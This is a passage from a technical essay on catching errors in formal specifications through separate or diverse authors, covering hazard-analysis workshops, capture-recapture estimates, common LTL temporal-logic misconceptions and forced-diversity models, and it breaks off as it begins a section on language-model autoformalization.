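Chance could explain why both teams missed this failure, although it looks like a shared blind spot. Each team listed about a third of the failures on the other's list. If each had a one-in-three chance of thinking of any given failure, independently of the other, both would miss about 44 per cent of all failures. It is surprising that two teams of hospital staff missed such a common one, but frequent failures don't necessarily come to mind.

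In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group brainstormed with "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other worked through possible failures step by step and listed 72. If partial matches count as half, each group missed about two-thirds of the risks the other found. The second group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further, and none of the 12 had a full match on the first group's list.

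Most omissions found in the workshops were not shared, so comparing the lists was worthwhile. Similarly, five of the seven faults that came from omissions and ambiguities in the PODS reactor programs affected only one program. But both comparisons are biased in the same way, because comparison cannot reveal an omission that everyone shares.

Potts and colleagues could look for shared omissions because they had other records of the service's problems. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major source of risk, but both workshops largely missed it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood samples. Both also missed the possibility that a patient's paper record might not match the electronic one.

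Both groups had worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. Potts and colleagues blame this diagram for much of what the groups left out. One group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the process. The diagram therefore had much the same effect as a fixed list of propositions.

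The workshops do not isolate the effect of separate authorship, because the groups used different methods and one had six hours while the other had two. Both had the same facilitators, who may have made the lists more alike. Still, the results suggest that the omissions teams share most are cases the starting material excludes. Among the cases it does not exclude, separate teams may leave out quite different things.

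Prokop concludes from the aerospace incidents that if a project wants dissimilar software, the dissimilarity should begin with the requirements and continue through testing. None of the 55 incidents came from a programming language, compiler or operating system, so varying those would have done little to prevent them.

### Noticing that something is missing

A person who reads a requirement could ask about the gap, but an experiment from 1978 suggests that people are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing college students a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

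Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. In one version, these were the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree had attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems" and another 39 per cent to those three branches, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent when the branches were removed. It only doubled, and the students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see.

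Professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In another study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations for the effect: availability (people don't think of the missing causes), ambiguity (they are unsure which causes each branch covers) and credibility (they trust whoever drew the tree). Any of these could affect specification authors. For example, an author may well assume that an operator who cared about fires would have mentioned them.

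The experiment measured people's estimates of how much was missing, not their ability to name it. A mechanic asked to list every cause of a starting failure would surely have remembered the ignition. But the participants had an "all other problems" category to remind them that the diagram might be incomplete, and an author given one sentence about batteries has no such reminder.

### Estimating how many cases are missing

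Comparing two authors' lists can help estimate how many cases both have missed. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one author lists *n*₁ cases, another lists *n*₂, and *m* cases appear on both lists. The second author has found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first author's cases. If that is also the share of all cases that the second author found, the total number of cases is

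N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For example, if one author lists 20 cases and another lists 18, with 15 in common, the second has found three-quarters of the first's cases. If the second author's 18 cases are also three-quarters of all cases, the total is 24. The two lists together contain 20 + 18 − 15 = 23 different cases, so an estimated one case is missing from both.

The calculation assumes that the authors find cases independently and that all cases are equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 30 cases, six of which neither author could have thought of. The lists and the estimate of 24 would be the same, but seven cases would be missing instead of one.

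The estimate is also too low if some cases are merely harder to think of than others. Let *c*(x) be the chance that an author lists case x. With N cases in total, each isolated author lists about N × E[*c*] of them, and about N × E[*c*²] appear on both lists. The estimate therefore comes to roughly

N × E[*c*]² / (E[*c*]² + Var(*c*))

Multiplying the lengths of two authors' lists and dividing by the number of cases they share gives an estimate of the total number of cases. The estimate is correct only if every case is equally likely to be listed, and it can be far too low when some are more obvious than others. The same kind of variation makes isolated programmers fail together more often than chance predicts. Suppose there are 100 cases, and each author lists each of 50 obvious ones with probability 0.9 and each of 50 obscure ones with probability 0.1. Each author lists about 50 cases and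 the two share about 41, which gives an estimate of 61. Together they have listed 59, so about two seem to be missing, when 41 are.

The estimate can instead be too high if the authors have different specialities, such as a battery engineer and a fire officer, because they might have very few cases in common. When the authors have similar backgrounds, though, a project should treat a high estimate as a warning but not be reassured by a low one.

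Potts and colleagues applied the method to their two workshops and estimated that 190 risks might exist. The groups had listed about 110 different risks between them, so about 80 would have been missing from both lists. The estimate is probably too low, because the shared diagram made some risks very unlikely to appear on either list.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same risk. When two researchers first matched the lists independently, they reached only moderate agreement. They later added a category for partial matches and counted each as half. The formula would have given a total of about 265 if they had ignored partial matches, and about 150 if they had counted them as full matches. People who write formal specifications would have a similar problem. One clause can cover several cases, so they would first have to agree on what a case is.

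### Finding omissions without another author

Software can find some omissions in a single specification. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory for requirements written as tables. It automatically detects missing cases, among other errors. A small table for the warehouse robot shows the principle:

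| Battery full? | Job waiting? | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | leaves |
| yes | no | stays |
| no | yes | stays |

The table is complete if at least one row applies in every possible situation. The software therefore checks whether this formula is always true:

`(full and job) or (full and not job) or (not full and job)`

No row of the table applies when the battery is not full and no job is waiting, so the software reports that case as missing. It can also check that no two rows apply at once and give different instructions. Unlike a comparison of two specifications, the check for missing cases needs no second author and cannot miss a gap of the kind it looks for.

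However, it only covers the variables that someone chose to include. Once the author adds a fourth row, the table is complete, although it doesn't mention fires. Even adding `fire` to the list of variables would not be enough. The existing rows don't mention it, so they apply whether or not there is a fire, and every situation still has a row. The author would have to notice that the rows for a fire should be different.

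A checklist can help an author find variables they didn't think of. Leveson's *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* describes formal criteria for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements. There were 26 criteria in the mid-1980s, and the list later grew to more than 60. Trials on American and Japanese spacecraft supported their usefulness in detecting information that engineers commonly omit, and engineers have used them as a checklist on real systems. At the warehouse, a checklist might prompt the author to consider what the robot should do if the battery gauge stops sending readings. But a general checklist for control systems may not mention a fire in the building.

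Formal notation may help even without a special check. Bishop reports that, in the experiments that used several specifications, relatively formal notations generally reduced faults caused by incompleteness and ambiguity. He was less sure that routinely using more than one specification was worthwhile.

People can watch a specified system in simulation and object to behaviour they don't want. This can expose an omission that involves only familiar variables, such as a robot that charges fully and then never leaves. Prokop recommends setting aside part of a project's testing for abnormal situations and unexpected inputs, because tests derived from the requirements exercise only the code that exists. Random inputs can help because a computer may generate a combination that no engineer would have considered, but it can't generate a fire if the simulator doesn't model fires. Prokop also advises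 testing with real sensors, whose faults may not be in anyone's model.

Incidents in the field can involve variables that nobody listed. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that engineers continue to discover requirements after complex systems such as spacecraft enter service. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, they studied the requirements changes that followed problems after launch on seven spacecraft. At the English hospitals, incident reports revealed the omitted doses.

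But incident reports are written after something goes wrong, and they cover only what people notice and report. In the hospital study, the reports that matched failures the teams had foreseen all described minor harm or none, while the teams had also listed failures that could cause major injury. Rare disasters may never appear in one organisation's records. A warehouse that has never had a fire won't have a report of one, so its operator would do better to look at incidents in other warehouses too.

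## Shared misreadings of temporal operators

An author who has thought of every case can still write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. Temporal logic operators have everyday names, such as "until" and "eventually", and authors working independently may make the same mistake of giving them their everyday meanings.

Greenman and colleagues began the work behind *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In 2020, 90 students on an American logic course wrote questions and answered each other's. The team reused the questions that revealed the most misconceptions with 57 students the following year, then with 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and finally with 11 students who explained their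 reasoning aloud.

Participants described formulas in English and wrote formulas for English sentences. From the second round on, they also judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula.

### The main mistakes

Most of the questions were about a panel of coloured lights. Each row of the table shows a trace on which the formula gives the wrong result, if the author meant what the third column says.

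| Mistake | Formula | What the author means | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | `red implies F blue` | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | `{} {red} {}` | accepts |
| Missing "eventually" | `red` | Red is on at some point | `{} {red} {}` | rejects |
| Weak "until" | `red U blue` | Red stays on until blue comes on, if it ever does | `{red} {red} {red}` | rejects |
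| Exclusive "until" | `red U blue` | Red stays on until blue comes on, and goes off at that moment | `{red} {red, blue} {}` | accepts |
| Wrong moment | `G(red implies blue)` | Whenever red is on, blue is on in the next state | `{red} {blue} {}` | rejects |
| Extra operator | `(G red) U (not red)` | Red stays on until it goes off | `{red} {red} {}` | rejects |
| Eager "eventually" | `F(red and X(G(not red)))` | Red is on in exactly one state | `{red} {} {red} {}` | accepts |
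| Spreading "next" | `G(not X(X(X red)))` | Red is never on for three states in a row | `{red} {red} {red} {}` | accepts |

The most common mistake people made when writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula is evaluated only at the first state, so `red implies F blue` requires nothing if red is off at the start.

English encourages the exclusive reading of "until". Prasad and colleagues give the example "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which suggests that the motor then stops, although `U` doesn't require it to.

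The eager "eventually" is harder to spot. Someone who makes this error is thinking of the first time red comes on, but any suitable moment satisfies `F`. In the trace shown, red never comes on again after the second time, so the formula is true. The slides for *Little Tricky Logics* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) suggest that people may be assuming good behaviour that they haven't written down.

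The wording of a sentence also affects how people translate it. In *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic*, Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues analysed a very large collection of student translations, though not into temporal logic. Students had particular trouble telling "if" from "if and only if", and word order affected their answers.

### Error rates

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reported further surveys, some of which covered a version of LTL in which every trace ends. The participants included leading researchers at a symposium on that logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers in both studies.

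| Group | Writing formulas | Describing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| American logic students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| American logic students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |
| American beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 63% | 39% |
| British students, 2023 | 21% | 16% |
| British students, 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| Symposium experts, 2023 | 34% | 20% |

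Every group did worse at writing formulas than at describing them, and writing is what a specification author has to do. The groups are not strictly comparable because they answered different questions. For example, the beginners' second set was harder than their first. The experts also had only 15 minutes at the symposium, although some finished later.

The error rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary sentences, because the team chose questions that tended to produce mistakes. Training can help a great deal. The British students of 2023 correctly answered 92 per cent of an earlier questionnaire on standard LTL.

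### How many people made the same mistake

How often two people make the same mistake matters most for comparing specifications. The best evidence concerns the sentence "Red is on exactly once" and a slightly longer version of it. In the 2024 study, 14 people gave the eager answer, `F(red and X(G(not red)))` or its finite-trace counterpart: four British students from 2023, two from 2024, four American students and four of the experts.

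Each expert saw two of the five writing questions, chosen at random, so only about ten of the 24 would have seen this one. Judging by the number of answers, about 70 people tried to formalize the sentence, and one in five of them made this mistake. Among the experts the share was about 40 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could be much lower or higher.

The earlier surveys give a similar figure. Twelve of the 57 students, three of the 11 and two formal-methods researchers made the same error with "eventually". Greenman and colleagues had also seen the error in a robotics paper and in talks.

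When asked to write that red can't stay on for three states in a row, eight of 31 beginners wrote `G(not X(X(X red)))`, which forbids red in every state from the fourth on and allows it in the first three. After the lecture, three of 24 made the same mistake.

Both studies mainly group answers by type of mistake. Measuring how often two people wrote equivalent formulas would require analyzing the raw answers, which are public.

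Prasad, Austen and colleagues reused some of these answers in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026). People trained in LTL had given 374 answers for three sentences, and 211 were wrong. At that error rate, both answers would be wrong in about a third of randomly chosen pairs. Many of those pairs would still disagree, because there are many ways to be wrong. The researchers list eight different wrong formulas for the sentence about red being on once.

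### An estimate for isolated authors

If a share *p* of authors makes a particular mistake, *k* authors chosen separately all make it with probability *pᵏ*. The table uses two values of *p* for the eager "eventually", the overall share and the share among experts.

| Share who make the mistake | Two authors | Three authors | Four authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% |

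With *p* at 20 per cent, a second author avoids the first author's mistake four times out of five. That makes a second author useful, but a long specification offers many chances to err. If two authors each had an independent 20 per cent chance of making a particular mistake at each of ten places, they would share at least one mistake about 34 per cent of the time.

Two authors can also share this error while writing different formulas. If one writes `F red` and the other writes the eager formula, comparing the two can rule out `F red` but not the eager formula, because both allow red to come on twice.

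The estimate is based on short sentences about lights and locomotives. Participants worked alone and were not asked to test their formulas with a tool. Professionals who use a solver and discuss their work might make fewer of these mistakes. But the survey sentences were meant to be clear, whereas authors working from real requirements can also misunderstand what the commissioners want.

### Authors who learned from the same source

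Like a shared clarification, a shared class or tool can make authors' mistakes coincide at a rate above *pᵏ*. For example, students in the two British classes had to specify, for finite traces, that blue is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates from then on. Eight answers in 2023 but only one in 2024 wrongly allowed a trace with a single blue state.

About 18 students answered each year, so about 44 and 6 per cent of them made the mistake, an average of 25. Two authors drawn separately from the combined classes would both make it about 6 per cent of the time. Two from the same class, with either class equally likely, would both make it about 10 per cent of the time. The difference between the classes could be partly due to chance. The 2024 class had also done a revised version of the exercise that introduced finite traces, which may have taught them to avoid the mistake.

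Notation can also cause shared errors. In 2021 the American students used a tool that called the "next" operator `after`. Some wrote `red after (not red)`, as they might in English. The tool treated the space before `after` as "and", so the formula was valid but had a different meaning. The course later renamed the operator `next_state`, which seems to have helped, and the board of the Alloy modelling language agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

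### Whether a reader would notice

When two authors agree on a wrong formula, a reviewer might still catch the mistake. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check specifications in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to temporal operators. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

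Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They usually recognized valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

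Siu told MIT News that even people who work on formal methods aren't really trained to check specifications in this way. But the rules were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than those of a real system. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, with no significant difference between people who had active learning, people who also got feedback, and people who had neither.

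The task was harder than checking one short LTL formula, because participants had to work out what a team might do under the rules. Still, a tendency to approve specifications is a particular problem when two authors have already agreed on one.

### Testing for known mistakes

A project can test for a common mistake directly instead of hoping that another author avoids it. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) provides much of what such a test needs. The paper's LTL Tutor is a website that alters correct formulas using rules based on known misconceptions. One rule removes an "always", and another replaces "eventually" with "always". Learners then choose between the correct formula and the altered ones.

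By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 per cent of them wrongly. A misunderstanding about where "always" applies accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers. Another 24 per cent came from expecting a formula to require more than it does, and 19 per cent from confusing how operators such as "always" and "until" apply to different states. These figures can't be used as a value for *p*, because the tutor includes the mistakes among the answers it offers and gives learners more practice on operators they find difficult. The figures suggest that people outside the original surveys also find the mistakes plausible.

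A project could apply the same rules to a finished formula. Software would discard any variant that means the same as the original, find a trace that distinguishes each remaining variant from it, and show the traces to the commissioner. The formula may already contain the mistake, so the software would also have to apply the rules in reverse. This is easy for a missing "always", which can go in only a few places. It is harder for the eager "eventually", because the correct formula is `(not red) U (red and X(G(not red)))` and someone has to supply the condition on the earlier states.

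The tutor's rule for weak "until" would need replacing. It turns `p U q` into the equivalent `(p U q) and F q`, so no trace would distinguish the two formulas. Swapping strong and weak "until" would test for the mistake.

Suppose the commissioner judges a relevant trace correctly with probability *q*. A test aimed at the mistake then exposes it with probability *q*, however many authors share it. If a fraction *p* of authors make the mistake, a second author exposes it with probability at most (1 − *p*)*q*, because that author must first avoid it. The test therefore catches at least 1.25 times as many cases as a second author if 20 per cent of authors make the mistake, and at least 2.5 times as many if 60 per cent do.

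But a test of this kind finds only catalogued mistakes, whereas a second author might avoid one that nobody has yet named. In the 2024 study, 50 of the 232 wrong formulas fitted no category, although some came from people who had trouble with the syntax or made no real attempt. Greenman and colleagues also admit that they had overlooked the spreading "next", even though novices had made that mistake in earlier work.

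No experiment has directly compared adding an author with testing for known mistakes. The closest is a study of PICK, a tool that Prasad and colleagues built to choose between candidate formulas by asking people to judge examples. The candidates were the correct formulas and wrong ones that trained people had written. Fifty online workers, who were not assumed to know LTL, judged traces for each of the three sentences without seeing any formulas. They typically judged 8 to 13 traces per sentence.

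The workers reached the correct formula 56 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the trained people who had written formulas themselves. Only the result for "red is on in exactly one state" was significantly better. The comparison used answers from earlier surveys instead of assigning people to groups at random, and the workers had an advantage because their candidates always included a correct formula. They still failed 44 per cent of the time, so judging traces does not guarantee a correct formula either.

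Another part of the study is closer to the case where all authors are wrong. It used four regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, as candidates for matching a valid date, and none was correct. Only 26 per cent of the people who read the expressions noticed this, while about two-thirds of those who judged examples rejected all four. Judging examples can therefore reveal that every candidate is wrong, provided the examples include cases the candidates get wrong.

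In the warehouse case, replacing one kind of "until" with the other in Author A's formula gives Author B's. A team with only Author A could therefore have tried the replacement and asked the warehouse operator whether a robot with a broken charger may stay on the dock forever. But neither kind of "until" requires the battery to be full when the robot leaves, so this test would not have revealed the problem that Author C's formula exposed, a robot leaving with a flat battery.

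## Making authors differ: languages, methods and backgrounds

Authors who work separately may still find the same cases hard if they have similar training and tools. A project can use *forced diversity*, deliberately varying the teams' languages, methods or backgrounds so that they make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, call each such choice a "diversity-seeking decision". They introduced the term because people often confuse the decision with its result. A manager can require two teams to use different notations, but this doesn't guarantee that they will make mistakes on different cases.

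The argument for forcing authors to differ is strongest where a mistake is common. If 90 per cent of authors would make a particular mistake, two authors working separately would both make it 81 per cent of the time, so a second author of the same kind adds little. A different method might make the mistake rare.

### Two difficulty functions

Eckhardt and Lee's model gives all authors the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each method its own. Write θA(x) for the chance that an author using method A is wrong about case x, and θB(x) for the same chance under method B. If the authors work separately, both are wrong about x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over the cases that come up in use, this gives

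P(both wrong) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. When A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance of θ, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods could in theory do better than independence.

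Suppose method A is to hire battery engineers as authors and method B is to hire warehouse supervisors. The table uses invented error rates for four equally common situations.

| Situation | Engineer wrong | Supervisor wrong | Two engineers both wrong | Two supervisors both wrong | One of each, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full battery loses charge overnight | 10% | 50% | 1% | 25% | 5% |
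| The gauge reads too high in the cold | 10% | 30% | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| An urgent order arrives during charging | 30% | 10% | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| A forklift blocks the way out of the dock | 50% | 10% | 25% | 1% | 5% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 9% | 9% | 4% |

If errors were independent, both authors would be wrong 6.25 per cent of the time. Two authors from the same profession are both wrong more often than that. In a mixed pair, both are wrong only 4 per cent of the time, because the covariance between their errors is −0.0225.

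A mixed pair can be worthwhile even when the covariance is positive. For any two methods,

P(two A authors wrong) + P(two B authors wrong) − 2 × P(one of each wrong) = E[(θA − θB)²]

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. A mixed pair therefore leaves, on average, no more shared errors than a pair who both use one method chosen by coin toss. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) likewise finds that forcing diversity is robust in the worst case when nobody knows how reliable each method will be.

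The choice is harder for a manager who knows that one method is better. If supervisors made twice as many errors as engineers in every situation, a supervisor paired with an engineer would share errors 8 per cent of the time, barely better than two engineers. Littlewood and colleagues point out, however, that two mediocre methods that differ enough may make a better pair than the two best methods.

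These results concern cases that every author gets wrong, which are the cases that matter when a competent judge settles each disagreement. They don't carry over to majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that a vote among three programs, each written with a different but equally reliable method, can do worse than a vote among three programs all written with one of those methods.

### Whether negative covariance occurs

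When Littlewood and Miller applied their model to Knight and Leveson's data, they found a positive correlation. Popov and colleagues report that pairs with one program from each university failed together on 10.9 inputs per million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.4 per million, so almost all of the observed rate is covariance. But neither university imposed a particular method, so the experiment tested separation, not forced diversity.

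Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call this case rather contrived. The calculation also required 13 programs written with one method and 29 with the other, more than any ordinary project would have.

### Ways for specifications to differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make specifications differ. The simplest is to write the same requirement in different notations. For example, one author might write the dock rule as an LTL formula and another might draw a diagram of the robot's states.

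Authors can also specify different properties that imply the same behaviour. One could require that the robot never leaves its dock without a full battery. Another could give a procedure that locks the wheels when the robot docks, releases them when the battery is full, and locks them again if the charge drops before the robot leaves. A robot that follows the procedure satisfies the property. In a looser arrangement, both specifications are meant to meet a higher-level requirement, but nobody knows whether either implies the other.

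Finally, a project can ask its authors to specify different behaviours. One specification might describe the whole charging policy, while a simpler one requires only that no robot leave with less than half a charge. These two formulas should not be equivalent, so the full comparison described earlier would report differences that are not errors. The project can still check in one direction, because every trace that the detailed specification accepts should also satisfy the simple limit.

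Littlewood and Strigini like this arrangement because a simple check is easier to get right, but they warn that the two parts may depend on the same faulty assumption. For instance, a program that manages files and another that checks them for damage both rely on the same description of how the files are stored.

### How a notation could change the errors

People can find the same task much easier or harder depending on how it is presented. Littlewood and Strigini cite a laboratory version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that used cups of liquid instead of rings. This version was much easier because the cups made the stacking rule obvious. People also find noughts and crosses easier than a mathematically identical game in which they pick numbers and try to get three that add up to 15.

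Littlewood and Strigini expect the most benefit from notations that differ in style. A declarative specification states properties that must hold, while an operational one describes steps to carry out, and the two may lead their authors to see the problem differently. Two similar notations, such as two kinds of state diagram, would probably protect only against slips that are common in one and rare in the other.

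The sentence "Red is on exactly once" shows how this could work. Many people in the LTL surveys wrote a formula for it that allows red to come on several times, as long as there is a last time. Someone drawing a state diagram would probably draw three states, for before, during and after the red light. Red is off in the first and last, so that mistake would be hard to make. But an ordinary state diagram doesn't require a system to leave a state, so its author might allow red never to come on, which the faulty formula forbids. The two authors would be wrong about different traces, so comparing their specifications would expose both errors.

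This example is only plausible, since the surveys did not ask anyone to draw diagrams. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar suggestion about methods, which they also call speculation. One team could begin with "use cases", stories about people using the system, and the other with a systematic analysis of every input. The stories may help the first team describe behaviour completely, and the analysis may help the second cover unusual conditions.

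### Experiments with several notations

In 1983, John Kelly and Avizienis ran the best-known experiment on specification languages. Programmers wrote 18 programs from three specifications of one problem, one each in OBJ (a formal algebraic language), PDL (a language for describing program designs) and English. Knight and Leveson report 21 related faults from the experiment, so using three languages did not prevent related mistakes.

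We can learn little from the results about how much the languages helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 27 per cent for one program and 20 per cent for three voting together. The programs were too unreliable for voting to help much. Even if three programs failed independently, each 27 per cent of the time, they would produce a wrong majority 18 per cent of the time. The programs also ran on only 100 inputs, possibly chosen to be difficult, and nobody tested whether their failures were independent.

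Knight and Leveson object mainly that one person wrote all three specifications, so their independence was "syntactic only". Any misunderstanding that person had could appear in all three. The experiment could therefore show how a notation affects the programmers who read it, but not whether different notations lead specification authors to make different mistakes.

In 1981, Ramamoorthy and colleagues developed two specifications independently in the same formal language. To separate the effect of the notation from that of the author, an experiment would need several authors for each notation and a reliable way to judge their work.

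The PODS reactor project used two specifications, two programming languages and three teams. It produced too few programs, with too many differences between them, to show which difference mattered. The faults it found by comparing the programs came from the requirements, which preceded both specifications. After reviewing PODS and the 1983 experiment, Littlewood and Strigini saw no clear reason to expect diverse specification languages to do substantially better than separate development alone.

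Littlewood and Strigini were more impressed by a later study, though they call its evidence anecdotal. McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, examined nine programs for a communication protocol, written from specifications in three formal languages. According to Littlewood and Strigini, programs written from one of the specifications tended to share implementation details that the other programs lacked. The investigators could not find a direct cause.

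This suggests that a notation can influence people without their noticing. It may make programs written from different specifications less alike, but it may also make programs written from the same specification more alike. Programs that share details don't necessarily share failures, and the people influenced were again programmers reading a specification.

The case for varying the programming language is weaker. Bishop reports that highly structured languages tended to produce fewer faults, but that the choice of language had little effect on how often programs shared specification or design faults. Ron and colleagues found that having AI agents write programs with different languages, harnesses and models did not amount to using fundamentally different methods in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

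### What the differences cost

The more two specifications differ in form, the harder it is to check that they agree. Software can compare an LTL formula with a state diagram if the diagram has a precise meaning, because it converts the formula into a similar diagram. It can't do this with an English text. If both specifications come from a higher-level formal document, a team can check each against that document, but this won't necessarily reveal incompatible details their authors added.

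Bishop sees the risk that diverse specifications won't be equivalent as a reason to use one good method, unless someone can prove their equivalence. That makes sense when programs written from the specifications must run side by side, because an unnoticed difference could cause trouble. When the purpose is to find authoring errors, differences are useful if somebody has time to investigate them.

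An unsuitable language can add errors. Littlewood and Strigini describe an experiment in which programmers who had to write a control program in Prolog, a language based on logic, ended up using it to imitate an ordinary step-by-step language. The result was probably less reliable and hardly any more diverse. Suitability also depends on the person, since a notation that comes naturally to a mathematician may be obscure to a control engineer.

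When a requirement changes, engineers have to update every specification. Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers generally find it substantially harder and more expensive to keep several specifications logically equivalent than to maintain one. A project that uses the second specification only to find errors could avoid much of this work and expense by keeping just the corrected version. But it would then have no second specification to compare with the first when requirements change.

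### Authors with different backgrounds

Knight and Leveson's programmers had fairly varied backgrounds. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 12 already had degrees, in subjects that included mathematics, computer science, astronomy, biology and management science. Their experience ranged from none to more than ten years. Even so, the programmers gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. To protect their identities, Knight and Leveson did not publish which background went with which program, so readers can't check whether people from different fields shared fewer faults.

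All of these people were computing students solving a geometry problem, for which a degree in biology would be of little use. Background should matter more when it gives some authors relevant knowledge that others lack. Littlewood and Strigini report that in the NASA experiment, experts in the application wrote the specification, but the programmers were not experts and needed many clarifications. Bishop attributes the near-identical faults in their programs largely to misunderstandings of the specification or of the problem. An author who understood the application might have avoided some of these faults and so disagreed with the others.

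Littlewood and Strigini discuss choosing staff so that each team is strong on a different class of situations, but doubt that many projects could arrange it. They also describe a dilemma for a project that has two experts in different aspects of a system. It can give one expert to each team, which keeps the teams apart but leaves each without some of the available knowledge. Or it can share both experts between the teams, which improves each version but may lead both teams to think alike.

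Separating the experts is more attractive for specifications that will be compared than for programs that have to run. Only one of the two authors needs to know that batteries lose charge overnight, because the commissioners will learn it from the resulting disagreement. The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer and a programmer who separately encode a statute. It fails if the shared list of propositions cannot express what the expert knows.

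There is less evidence that choosing authors with different personalities helps. Littlewood and Strigini advise against selecting staff by personality unless better evidence appears. They cite a 1995 experiment by Westerman and colleagues that found a benefit from combining different techniques but none from combining people with different personal characteristics.

In the two hospital studies described earlier, using different methods did not appear to make separate teams' lists less alike. The overlap was about a third both for the teams that shared a method of hazard analysis and for the workshops that used different ones. The comparison is weak because the studies covered different services and counted matches differently. Both workshops also had the same mix of professions, so we can't tell from them how a different mix would have affected the overlap.

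### Choosing with little evidence

Separate authorship is the best supported of these practices, because experiments have repeatedly shown that separately written programs fail on partly different inputs. Using different techniques has some experimental support. The evidence for using different notations is mainly anecdotes and psychological research into other tasks, while the argument for choosing authors from different professions is mainly that it seems plausible. Littlewood and Strigini recommend adopting any measure that is cheap, potentially useful and not obviously harmful. They add that the benefits may not add up. Once two authors see a problem differently enough, a further difference may achieve nothing or force one of them to use a worse tool.

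The number of disagreements can be a misleading measure of whether a new kind of author has helped a project. The next table extends the invented example. The first author is a battery engineer, and the careless engineer errs twice as often as the first in every situation.

| Second author | Disagreements | First author's errors exposed | Errors both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another engineer | 32% | 16% | 9% |
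| A supervisor | 42% | 21% | 4% |
| A careless engineer | 39% | 7% | 18% |

The careless engineer produces nearly as many disagreements as the supervisor, but most of them come from the engineer's own mistakes. The commissioners can't see the last column, but once they have judged the disagreements, they can count how often the second author was right and the first was wrong. That count measures how much the second author has contributed.

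## Agreement among language models that translate requirements into logic

A language model can write ten specifications of a requirement faster than a person can write one. Researchers call translation from ordinary language into a formal language *autoformalization*. Because extra translations are quick to produce, several systems treat agreement among them as a sign that they are right, and accept the formula without human review. The most important figure for such a system is the error rate among the formulas it accepts.

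### From several translations to one formula

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. One model translates a sentence several times, or several models translate it once each. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, so repeated attempts can differ.
2. A solver tests each pair of formulas for equivalence. LTL formulas need the automaton check described earlier. For formulas about numbers or lists, researchers use an *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for values that make one formula true and the other false.
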